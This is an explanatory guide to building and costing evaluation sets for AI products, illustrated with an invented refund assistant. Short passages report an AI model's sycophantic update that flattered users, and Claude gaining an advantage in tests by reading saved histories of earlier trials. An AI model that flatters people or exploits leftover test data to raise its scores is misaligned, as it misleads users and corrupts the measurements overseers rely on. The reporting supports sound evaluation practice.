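# Building and maintaining evaluation sets for AI products: cost and value

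## What is an evaluation set for an AI product?

An evaluation set is a collection of test cases, with a way of grading the answers, that a team uses to measure how well an AI product does its job. Practitioners usually just say "evals". The team runs the set whenever it changes a prompt, the language model or a tool, and compares the result with the previous one. The idea comes from software testing, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and most questions have many acceptable answers, so a test can rarely just compare the output with a stored string.

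Many companies build AI products without an evaluation set, or with only a rudimentary one. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 17 had little confidence that a model update improved their product, 7 had no explicit criteria for judging it, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but the results match what consultants report. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes an assistant for estate agents whose progress stalled because each fix caused new failures elsewhere, and the team had little more than impressions to judge its overall performance by.

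This section illustrates the terms with an invented product, a refund assistant for an online shop. It reads customers' messages, looks up the order and the shop's refund policy, and can issue a refund itself. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 a month |
| Pass rate | 80% |
| Domain expert | $60 an hour; 5 minutes to grade a conversation, so $5 a judgement |
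| Engineer | $100 an hour |
| Loss per wrong answer | $3 |

On these assumptions, the assistant gets 4,000 conversations a month wrong, at a loss of $12,000. Paying the expert to read all 20,000 would cost $100,000, more than eight times the loss. The shop can only afford to grade a small number of conversations, so it needs to choose carefully which ones to grade and how to grade them.

### One case, from request to grade

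A case is one test in the set, with a defined input and criteria for success. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on day 40, when the policy allows 30 days. The input is the customer's message, an order record and the policy text that the assistant can look up. To succeed, the assistant must issue no refund, tell the customer that the refund window has closed, and promise no exception.

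This needs to be written down carefully. If the policy counts from delivery but the case gives only the order date, two competent people could grade the same reply differently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, says that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict. A domain expert knows the product's subject and users well enough to say what a good answer is. In the shop, that might be a senior member of the support staff.

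Each attempt the assistant makes at the case is called a trial. A trial produces a trace, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Here, the trace includes the request, the order lookup, the retrieved policy text and the reply. Sources use different names for these terms. Anthropic calls a case a "task" and a trace a "transcript", while *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "test item" for a case.

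A grader then decides whether the output is good. The grader can be code, a person or another language model, and each would check something different in the day-40 case.

A code check queries the shop's database after the trial to confirm that no refund was recorded against the order. The check costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and catches an assistant that writes a polite refusal after it has already called the refund tool. τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, uses the same method. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent succeeds on it only if it changes the database to match the expected outcome. In the day-40 case, however, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so the check would also pass an assistant that crashed, or one that told the customer the money was on its way and then did nothing.

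The domain expert reads the conversation and judges what can't be checked against the database, such as whether the assistant gave the right reason for refusing, whether it mentioned the shop's other options for a late return, and whether its tone would lose a customer. This takes 5 minutes and costs $5. A model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade outputs, reads the same conversation and grades it against a rubric, a list of written criteria such as "the reply states that the 30-day window has closed" and "the reply does not promise a refund". It is much cheaper than the expert, but its verdicts are useful only if they agree with the expert's, which the team has to check.

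Most teams will want a mixture of grading methods. In a refund example from Anthropic, code confirms that the ticket is closed, the refund is processed and the conversation took no more than ten turns, while a model judge checks for empathy, a clear explanation and an answer based on the policy the assistant looked up. For the day-40 customer, the code would instead confirm that no refund was processed. Anthropic's guide recommends using code where possible, model judges where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

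There is good evidence against relying on the database check alone. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and then say how the conversation had gone. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from the check, since a single pass or fail cannot separate a finished task from a correct refusal. I would not take the participants' word as the truth either, because a customer who gets a refund on day 40 has every reason to call that a success, even if the shop's policy doesn't allow it. The expert judges by the shop's policy as well as the customer's experience.

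The pass rate is the share of cases, or of trials, that the graders pass. When a case has several graders, the simplest rule is that all of them must pass the output. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, arguing that an assistant that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Husain prefers a simple good-or-bad rating because finer ratings are harder to manage. The refund assistant's 80% pass rate does not include partial credit.

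That 80% can describe two different products. Suppose every case gets three trials. If each trial has an independent 80% chance of passing, a case will pass all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If instead the assistant always passes four-fifths of the cases and always fails the rest, 80% of the cases will pass all three. The first assistant is unreliable on every case, while the second has specific gaps that someone can find and fix. Anthropic suggests the stricter measure, success on every trial, for products whose customers expect the same treatment each time. Husain calls the required pass rate a product decision that depends on the failures a company is willing to tolerate.

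### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

A public benchmark is a shared set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Besides its model, the refund assistant has a prompt, tools that look up orders and issue refunds, and a retrieval step that fetches the policy. Any of these can fail even if the model is excellent.

Lu and colleagues measured how much the rest of the product matters by running the same models inside different commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 inside Claude Code and 53.45 inside Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 inside Claude Code and 54.91 inside GitHub Copilot. They repeated the runs only for the best combination, where the overall interval was about ±1.8 points, so small differences elsewhere in their results mean little. Gaps of 11 and 15 points are harder to attribute to chance. The kind of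 work mattered even more. No combination scored above 38.91 on the human-resources tasks, while the best reached 88.09 on procurement.

An AI product can get worse even when its underlying models haven't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the models: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from a session, and an instruction to keep replies short. The service that outside developers use to access the same models was unaffected, so a benchmark run there would have missed the decline in Claude Code.

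Benchmarks are also further from real work than their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These choices affect construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim that people draw from it. For example, a model's high score on exam questions may be no evidence of how well it handles late returns for a shop.

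The retail half of τ-bench covers returns and is about as close as a public test comes to the refund assistant, but a high score there would not show how the assistant does with a shop's own customers. The test applies another shop's policies, and a language model usually plays the customer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and volunteered their details up front. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. With real participants, on a smaller selection of tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts in Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts in African American Vernacular English.

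Public benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to try first, according to the documentation for vitals, the tidyverse project's evaluation package for the R programming language. After that, the team should evaluate the product itself. The shop's own set must also be valid. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that tests for a customer-facing application resemble real use in their prompts, style of interaction and difficulty. If every request in the set is polite, complete and correctly spelled, the pass rate will overstate how well the assistant handles real requests.

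### Capability sets and regression sets

Teams use evaluation sets in two ways, and how they should interpret a pass rate depends on which. A regression set holds cases that the product already handles. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and the team reruns it to check for a drop, which would signal that the product has got worse. A capability set holds cases that the product often fails, so its pass rate is expected to start low and rise as the product improves.

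Once the refund assistant correctly refuses the day-40 customer on every trial, that case belongs in the regression set. A case where a customer paid partly with a gift card and wants to return half of a discounted bundle might stay in the capability set for months. Anthropic describes cases "graduating" from the capability set to the regression set as the product improves.

A single pass rate for both easy and hard cases can hide regressions. Suppose a set has 70 cases that the assistant reliably passes and 30 that it often fails. It passes all 70 and 10 of the 30, for a pass rate of 80%. After an engineer rewrites the prompt, it passes 65 of the 70 and 15 of the 30. The pass rate is still 80%, but five kinds of request that used to work now fail, and customers will notice those failures before they notice the improvements.

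### Beside monitoring, A/B tests and user feedback

An evaluation set is one of several ways to find out how a product is doing. Production monitoring tracks errors and other measures in live conversations. An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares how the two groups behave. User feedback consists of ratings, complaints and bug reports.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
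|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | Whether a change fixes or breaks known kinds of case, before customers meet it | Failures for which nobody has written a case |
| Production monitoring | What happens in real conversations, at full volume | Whether a given answer was right |
| A/B test | Whether a change alters what customers do | Why it does so, and anything outside the chosen measures |
| User feedback | Problems that nobody anticipated | Customers who say nothing |

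Some graders can be used both before and after launch. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks in testing and in production, and treating any difference between the results as a possible regression. The shop could search its database every night for refunds on orders past the 30-day limit. This would find refunds the assistant wrongly gave, but not ones it wrongly refused.

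Ratings are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that developers at Google rated an internal coding assistant in about 2% of conversations. If customers rated at the same rate, the shop would have 400 rated conversations a month out of 20,000, and the people who rate are unlikely to be typical. The day-40 customer may well give a correct answer a thumbs-down.

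A/B tests come closest to measuring what the business cares about, but they are slow. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) notes that each test uses up traffic, needs several days and competes for a limited slot. Whether an evaluation set can stand in for A/B tests is an open question for each product. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the A/B results of 20 candidate models, and none of the associations it shows was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 20 candidates, the comparison could have missed a moderate association, but the offline scores still gave no validated ranking of how the candidates would do with users.

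*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that a team deciding on a launch needs to know whether a *change* in the offline score predicts a *change* in the online outcome, which a good evaluation set does not guarantee. Similarly, in medicine, a biomarker can correlate with survival across patients but fail to predict a treatment's effect on survival. The paper proposes a rule, fitted to each class of change, for deciding whether to ship the change, drop it or send it to an A/B test.

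A/B tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The offline evaluations and the A/B test generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive test results. It began to roll the update back three days after the launch.

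In the Claude Code case, users were the first to report a problem, and Anthropic's evaluations at first failed to reproduce it. Weeks of internal testing had shown no visible regression from the instruction to keep replies short. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader group of evaluations. Anthropic withdrew the instruction and committed to running a broad suite on every later change to Claude Code's system prompt.

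## How is the first set built?

The first evaluation set usually starts with conversations users have already had with the product. Someone reads them and turns the important failures into cases. Each case needs a clear definition of success, an example of a correct answer and a grader. Before launch, there are no conversations to read, and practitioners disagree about how many cases a team should write at that stage.

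### Collecting traces

A first reading needs about 100 of the refund assistant's 20,000 monthly conversations. *AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), a guide whose authors teach a course on the subject, suggests a pool of roughly that size, covering different users and kinds of request. The traces have to be complete, because the expert can't tell from the chat alone whether a refusal was right. That also depends on the delivery date and the policy text that the assistant retrieved.

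The simplest way to pick traces is at random. At the assumed 80% pass rate, 100 random conversations would contain about 20 failures, which is enough to start with. If the assistant failed only 2% of the time, the sample would contain about two, and the team would have to search for more. It could read the longest conversations, the ones with bad ratings, or a few from each cluster of similar requests. But a long conversation may be good, and a model used to flag likely failures will tend to miss unfamiliar kinds, so *AI Evals* recommends keeping some random traces in every batch.

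Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes more sensitive details, so the shop may not be allowed to show them to everyone on the team. *AI Evals* recommends, in order of preference, real conversations that customers have agreed to share, review by experts who already have access, redacted traces, and, as a last resort, synthetic data. Redaction can damage a trace. If a tool shifts the dates in an order record to disguise the customer, a return on day 40 can become a return on day 25, which changes the correct answer.

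### Error analysis

Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong, and sorting and counting the failures. One domain expert should normally do the reading and have the final say. The expert writes a free-text note on each bad conversation, such as "says the window has closed, but the parcel only came three weeks ago". If a conversation has several errors, the usual advice is to note the first, since early errors cause later ones. For example, an assistant that looks up the wrong order will also get the date and the amount wrong.

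The notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, including problems unrelated to the model. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link. The expert should record the missing link and leave its causes until the team has decided which problems to fix.

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, says that writing a detailed rubric before reading any outputs is a common mistake. A reviewer working through a list can miss problems that aren't on it, and people's standards change as they see more outputs, which practitioners call criteria drift. A shop might decide in advance that the assistant should pass certain refunds to a human, and only realise after reading a few conversations how much the handover annoys customers. Atla's *What works (and what doesn't) when automating error analysis*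 offers some experimental support. Reviewers agreed most when they wrote open-ended critiques of individual steps, and agreed poorly when they used fixed categories or judged the whole trace at once. Atla sells tools built on this approach, so I would treat its evidence as suggestive.

Next, the expert groups similar notes into categories and counts the notes in each. The table shows a possible result for the refund assistant. The counts are assumptions, chosen to match the 80% pass rate.

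| Failure, in 100 random traces | Count | Was a refund due? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the 30 days from the order date instead of delivery, and refuses | 7 | Yes |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | 5 | Yes |
| Refuses a late return correctly but doesn't mention store credit | 4 | No |
| Refunds the wrong amount after a discount or gift card | 3 | Yes |
| Gives in and refunds a late return when the customer insists | 1 | No |
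| Total | 20 | 15 yes, 5 no |

A language model can suggest the groups, but the expert has to check them. A model might well group the first and last rows as "refund window errors", even though the assistant was too strict in one and too lenient in the other. An engineer who tried to fix both with one instruction would probably make one of them worse.

The counts show how common each failure is, but not how harmful. A failure that occurs once in 100 conversations may still deserve attention if each instance is expensive or drives customers away.

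### When to stop reading

The expert keeps reading traces until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing categories. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends reading at least 100 traces as a rule of thumb.

Their 2026 guide has a coding agent do part of the searching. The expert first annotates at least 30 traces alone, because early suggestions could bias their judgement. The agent then searches the rest of the pool for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. The guide still recommends reviewing at least 100 traces in total, and more while the expert is still learning from them, but the expert no longer has to read them all in sequence.

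A failure that affects 1% of the refund assistant's conversations happens 200 times a month. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 63% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 30 has a 26% chance. For a failure that affects 5% of conversations, the chances are above 99% with a sample of 100 and 79% with a sample of 30. So 30 traces will reveal most of the common problems, but an expert who has stopped learning anything new could easily have missed a rare and costly failure.

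Handing over the whole job is riskier. In September 2026, Husain tried a new Anthropic tool that builds evaluations inside Claude Code, using traces from an apartment leasing assistant. It found real problems, including some with formatting and handoffs to humans, and he rated it the strongest he had seen at finding issues in one go. But it prompted him to choose a failure to test before he had read the conversations, so he couldn't tell whether the failure it recommended was common or important. He advised holding off, and the tool's developer told him changes were coming.

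### Where cases come from

Some failures need only a simple test. If the refund assistant's prompt never says that the 30 days run from delivery, an engineer should add that sentence. A short code check can then detect whether the problem returns. Husain and Shankar would reserve elaborate graders for failures that persist after such repairs.

Production traces are only one source of cases. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks developers already run by hand before each release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that affect users most. A team can also have a language model write synthetic queries.

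| Source | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manual checks | Available before launch, and covers what the team cares about | Requests that nobody on the team thought of |
| Support tickets | Failures serious enough for a customer to complain | Mistakes that please the customer |
| Production traces | Real wording, and how often each failure occurs | Rare failures, unless the sample is large or targeted |
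| Synthetic queries | Rare combinations, and products with no users yet | How often anything happens, and how real customers behave |

A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain to this shop, but one who wrongly gets $80 back on day 40 won't. A set built only from support tickets would therefore push the assistant towards granting refunds it should refuse. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, similarly warn that user feedback leans towards negative experiences, and that privacy rules may restrict the use of user data. They distinguish "golden" sets, which people annotate, from cheaper "silver" sets, which models generate. They suggest seeding a silver set with a few human-annotated examples and having people improve it over time.

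### Generating synthetic cases

If someone simply asks a language model for test questions, it tends to produce generic and repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar recommend choosing a few dimensions along which requests vary, and combining their values. For a customer support bot they suggest issue type, customer mood and prior context. The refund assistant could use these values:

| Dimension | Values |
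|---|---|
| Issue type | Late return; damaged item; one item from a discounted bundle |
| Customer mood | Frustrated; neutral; happy |
| Prior context | New issue; follow-up; issue the customer thought was resolved |

Three values in each of three dimensions give 27 combinations. Team members write the first combinations by hand (Husain and Shankar suggest 20), which forces them to think about what customers ask. A model then generates more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a message. Separating these steps helps avoid repetitive phrasing. For "damaged item, frustrated, follow-up", the message might be, "I sent photos of the cracked lamp on Monday and nobody has replied. I want my money back."

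With so few values, the team could generate all 27 combinations and delete any that make no sense, which guarantees that the unusual ones are covered. When most combinations are impossible, it's better to ask the model for plausible ones directly, though this risks losing the rare cases that made synthetic data attractive. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) provides instructions that let a coding agent carry out this procedure.

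A message can serve as a test case only once the data it refers to exists. The lamp needs an order record with a price and a delivery date, and the earlier conversation must be stored where the assistant can find it. The team then runs each query through the whole assistant and reads the traces as it would read traces from real use.

Synthetic queries can mislead. The 27 combinations give each mood equal weight, so their pass rate doesn't measure how often the assistant fails in production. Models are also poor at imitating specialised documents, less common languages and dialects, and user groups underrepresented in their training data. The simulated shoppers in the study by Zhou and colleagues were more cooperative than real ones, and synthetic messages may well be too cooperative as well. A real customer might write "wheres my money" with no order number and mean a parcel that arrived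 two months ago.

To test a grader, a team needs bad outputs as well as good ones. Some teams ask a strong model to write bad answers on purpose, but Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, finds these either too exaggerated or too subtle. Yan prefers to run the task on a weaker model without telling it to fail, because its mistakes, such as losing track of a long conversation, are more like the ones customers will see.

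### Writing a case that two experts would grade alike

Written out precisely enough for two experts to agree on the verdict, the day-40 case might look like this. The details are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer wants a refund for a jacket that doesn't fit |
| Order record | One jacket, $80, delivered 40 days ago |
| Policy text | Refunds within 30 days of delivery; store credit up to day 60 |
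| Success | No refund; the reply says that the refund window has closed, offers store credit and promises no exception |
| Reference solution | No refund recorded, and the reply: "Your jacket arrived 40 days ago and our refund window is 30 days, so I can't refund it. You can still return it for store credit until day 60." |
| Graders | Code checks the order for refunds; the expert reads the reply |

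Everything the graders check should follow from what the assistant can see. If the policy text didn't mention store credit, the assistant would fail this case because it lacked the information to pass. Anthropic describes the same flaw in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. Some tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in one particular place.

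A reference solution is a known correct output that passes all the graders. It shows that the case is solvable and that the graders accept at least one good answer. The team should also try an output that ought to fail, to check that the graders reject bad answers. For a code check, *AI Evals* recommends passing and failing examples for every condition. Here the failing example could be the same polite reply with an $80 refund in the database.

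Broken test cases are common enough that it makes sense to check the test before the product when a score is very low. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is usually broken. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher found ambiguous instructions, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive program running the model, it scored 95%.

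The shop also has to reset its test database before every trial. Otherwise, a refund the assistant wrongly issued in the first trial will still be there in the second, and the code check will fail an assistant that behaved correctly. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by looking at the saved history of earlier trials.

### Choosing the cheapest adequate grader

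For each failure, the team should use the cheapest grader that can detect it. Code can detect four of the five failures in the invented error analysis, because each leaves the wrong refund, or no refund, in the database. The fifth failure is a missing offer of store credit. A search for the words "store credit" would catch some instances, but it would also pass a reply saying that store credit is unavailable. While the set is small, the expert can check for this failure by reading the replies.

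A model judge takes more work, since the team has to compare its verdicts with the expert's on 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. The judge's task should be narrow. The Anthropic tool that Husain tried combined four checks on call transfers into one pass-or-fail result, although three of them needed only code. He would have tested one error at a time. Anthropic's own guide also recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

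Graders should usually check the result rather than the steps taken to reach it. Anthropic has found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, found a better solution for the customer. A shop, however, might not want its assistant to find loopholes in its refund policy. If a step matters to the business, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the test case should include it as a requirement and a grader should check it.

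### Including cases where the assistant should not act

Refunds were due in 15 of the 20 failures in the invented error analysis. If those 20 became the whole set, an assistant that refunded everybody the correct amount could pass 75% of it. An engineer could therefore raise the pass rate by making the assistant more generous, and only five cases would test whether it gave refunds that weren't due.

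An evaluation set that tests only whether a model searches the web when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything. To avoid this when building web search evaluations for Claude.ai, Anthropic included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the evaluation.

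The refund assistant needs similar pairs. The shop could pair each return on day 25 that the assistant should refund with one on day 35 that it shouldn't, keeping the rest of the customer's wording the same. Days 30 and 31 are worth testing too. Suppose the shop adds 10 cases in which no refund is due, then 10 more from manual checks and synthetic queries, with refunds due in half of them. The set now has 40 cases, with refunds due in 20, so the assistant that refunds everybody can pass at most half.

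Half the cases in a balanced set come from known failures, so the set no longer resembles the shop's traffic. The assistant will score far below 80% on the first run even though nothing has got worse. The 100 random traces give a better estimate of how often customers get a wrong answer, and the 40 cases are for checking whether a change helps.

### How large should the first set be?

Advice on starting sizes varies partly because the numbers count different things. *We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, allows a rough first version with about five examples. Anthropic's *Eval-driven agent development* (2026), a recorded workshop, uses 10 cases. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests that the expert spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, which involves no stored cases.

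| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Examples in a rough first version | *We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too* |
| 10 | Cases in a workshop exercise | Anthropic |
| 20–50 | Cases in a first set, from real failures | Anthropic |
| 20–50 | Outputs to read after a significant change | *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* |
| At least 100 | Traces to read in error analysis | Husain and Shankar |
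| 100 or more | Cases that a regularly used set often grows to | *AI Evals* |
| More than 200, with 50–100 failures | Labelled outputs for developing and testing a model judge | Yan |

The two best-known figures, Anthropic's 20 to 50 cases and Husain and Shankar's 100 traces, are compatible. The refund assistant's 100 random traces contained 20 failures, which is the low end of Anthropic's range. For a product that fails less often, a team would have to read more traces, or choose them more selectively, to find as many. Anthropic argues that a small set can detect the effects of early changes to a product because those effects tend to be large. Both figures are practitioners' rules of thumb, not results from experiments that compared sets of different sizes. They are mainly useful for keeping a team from waiting until it has hundreds of cases.

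### Should the tests come before the feature?

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evaluations for a capability before building it, then works until the product passes them. Two engineers can read the same specification and imagine different behaviour in the edge cases, and writing the tests exposes the difference. Product requirements are also easy to turn into test cases early on, whereas a team that waits has to infer what counts as success from a live system. When a new model comes out, the team can quickly check whether it can do the job by running the tests that earlier models failed.

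Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "generally no". They argue that language models can fail in so many ways that a team can't predict which failures will matter. The team will get stuck deciding what to test, or spend its effort on measures that don't affect quality. They recommend writing graders for errors that someone has observed. They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors.

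Another letter from DeepLearning.AI, *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1*, gives a more basic reason for putting evaluations first, which is that a team has to decide what an error is before analysing errors. Husain and Shankar would presumably reply that people find out what they consider an error by reading outputs.

The refund assistant gives some support to each side. The shop has a refund policy before any code exists, and someone can write the day-25 and day-40 cases from it. Writing them forces the shop to decide whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery, a question behind the most common failure in the invented analysis. The cases also catch failures that nobody foresaw. For example, a check that the refund exists will catch an assistant that promises a refund but doesn't issue it. This is a real weakness in the argument from unpredictability,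 because testing the outcome doesn't require predicting how the product will fail.

The argument is much stronger for everything the policy doesn't cover. Before launch, the team might have built a judge for empathy and spent expert time labelling examples, then found that poor empathy hardly occurred and that customers were more bothered by not hearing about store credit. The team also couldn't have predicted how customers would phrase their requests, so even the sound cases would need rewriting with real messages.

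The two camps differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. Anthropic's own guide tells teams to draw their first cases from real failures, and its workshop on eval-driven development begins with an agent that already works, though unreliably. Anthropic first developed Claude Code by iterating quickly on feedback from employees and users, and added evaluations later, beginning with narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits. The two sides argue from different experience with their own products and clients. Anthropic builds features in the hope that a model due in a few months will make them work, so it has an unusually good reason to write tests that no current model can pass, while the shop has less use for such tests.

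For the refund assistant, I would write perhaps a dozen cases from the policy before building anything, all with code checks on the database. I would leave the rubric and any model judge until the expert has read real conversations. If the shop later wants the assistant to handle exchanges, I would follow the same order, starting with checks on the stock and payment records because we can specify in advance what a correct exchange should leave there. We can't do that for the quality of the conversation, so those criteria should again come after the expert has read real examples.

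## What does the first set cost?

Based on the table's figures, which are all assumptions, the refund assistant's first evaluation set costs $8,000, half for domain experts' time and half for an engineer's. Its 200 cases, including the 40 from the error analysis, give the shop a set it can use regularly.

| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reads 100 traces | 5 minutes each, 8.3 hours in all | $500 |
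| Expert writes 200 cases | 15 minutes each, 50 hours in all | $3,000 |
| Second expert grades 100 conversations | 5 minutes each, 8.3 hours in all | $500 |
| Engineer builds the tests | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Total | About 107 hours | $8,000 |

An expert can write a simple case in fifteen minutes. The expert has to supply every part of it, from the order record to the reference solution, but can reuse most of a case about a return on day 25 for one about a return on day 35. A case where the customer paid partly with a gift card and wants to return half of a discounted bundle will take longer, because the expert first has to work out what the shop owes.

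In the second grading, a colleague checks the written criteria by grading the same 100 conversations without seeing the first expert's verdicts. Where the two disagree, the criteria probably need another sentence.

The engineer spends the 40 hours saving complete traces, showing them to the expert in a readable form, setting up a test copy of the order database that resets before every trial, and writing the code checks and the script that runs them. This estimate is the least certain in the budget. A shop that already has a test copy of its order system might need half the time, and one that doesn't might need several times as much. Lu and colleagues list reproducing an agent's real software environment among the main challenges they met in building AlphaEval, their benchmark of commercial tasks.

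At these rates, a set of 40 cases instead of 200 would still cost the shop $5,600, only $2,400 less, because the reading, the second grading and the engineering cost the same either way.

The $8,000 budget leaves out management time. Someone with authority has to decide whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery, and the expert and the engineer have to talk to each other. A one-hour weekly meeting between the two for a month would add $640. The budget also leaves out a model judge, outside graders, and upkeep of the set, which needs its own yearly budget.

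### What drives each part of the cost

The cost of human grading is a product of four numbers:

cost = outputs × graders per output × hours per output × hourly rate

For the first line of the shop's budget, that is 100 × 1 × 1/12 × $60 = $500. Because the numbers multiply, the cost rises quickly when two of them are higher. Checking 100 ten-page investment reports, at an hour each, would cost $6,000 at the same rate, or $50,000 with an expert at $500 an hour.

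The time an expert spends on a case depends on the length of the input as well as the output. One of AlphaEval's tasks gives the agent 24 résumés and asks for the best six. A recruiter who advised Lu and colleagues put the normal pace of screening at 20 résumés an hour, so an expert would need 72 minutes to form an independent view of this one case, even though the answer is only six names.

That task still takes little work to grade, because the company had already decided whom to interview. Code compares the agent's six names with the real shortlist. A team should look for records like these before it pays anyone to write answers. The shop has thousands of old refund decisions in its database, but some will be wrong by its own policy because support staff sometimes give in to insistent customers. The expert would have to check a sample before treating the decisions as correct.

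When no such record exists, the grading method depends on how far a person can define "good" in checkable terms. In AlphaEval's procurement tasks, a program checks that the chosen parts meet the requirements and the price is right. Grading its investment reports requires a rubric that experts helped to write and a model judge to apply it.

Management time depends mostly on how much of the product's job nobody has written down. One of AlphaEval's partners, a company that handles clinical trial data, first described its need as converting Word documents into a structured data format. Meetings revealed that the job took four steps of reasoning: working out the phases of the trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to fields on a form, and checking the constraints between them. A set built from the first description would have tested the wrong thing. The shop should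 need less management time because it already has a written refund policy.

### What documented sets have cost

Published costs are scarce. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology and found that the papers often omitted what annotators were paid. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less about those people than dataset-building studies reported about their annotators. Most published figures come from research benchmarks, where the work can be very different from a product team's.

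The most expensive set here had the lowest cost per case. For *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) paid 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean a bank of exam questions from Chinese universities. Two graduate students in the relevant subject reviewed each question, and 78,009 questions passed. That is about 62 cents a question, compared with $15 for each of the shop's cases. The questions already existed, mostly with answers, so the annotators only had to reject the bad ones. A language model then rewrote the questions into more than 220,000 variants. Having people grade the outputs of 13 models, to validate the model judge, cost another $10,000, and running the models cost more than $5,000.

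A team can use this approach if it has something like an exam bank. A tax firm, for example, might have years of client questions with signed-off answers, and screening those would cost far less than writing new ones. The 62-cent figure won't apply to a team that has to invent an order record for every case.

*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that labels which human values each actor in a news story upholds or violates. To save money, the team used people only for labels that language models could not settle. Three models proposed labels, and three models checked the ones on which the first three had disagreed. Students settled the rest, which made up 9% of the 168,061 labels in the final dataset, but this still took 32 of them 455 hours over two and a half months.

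The students' work cost about $2,500 because some of them volunteered. The same 455 hours would cost $27,300 at the shop's $60 an hour, so the hours are a much better guide for a company than the dollars. The dataset also has more errors than a product team could easily accept. In a manual check of 285 samples, annotators judged the value labels correct about 84% of the time. Researchers who compare models on tens of thousands of examples may accept that error rate, but if one in six of the shop's 200 cases had the wrong expected answer, the engineer would spend days trying to fix correct behaviour.

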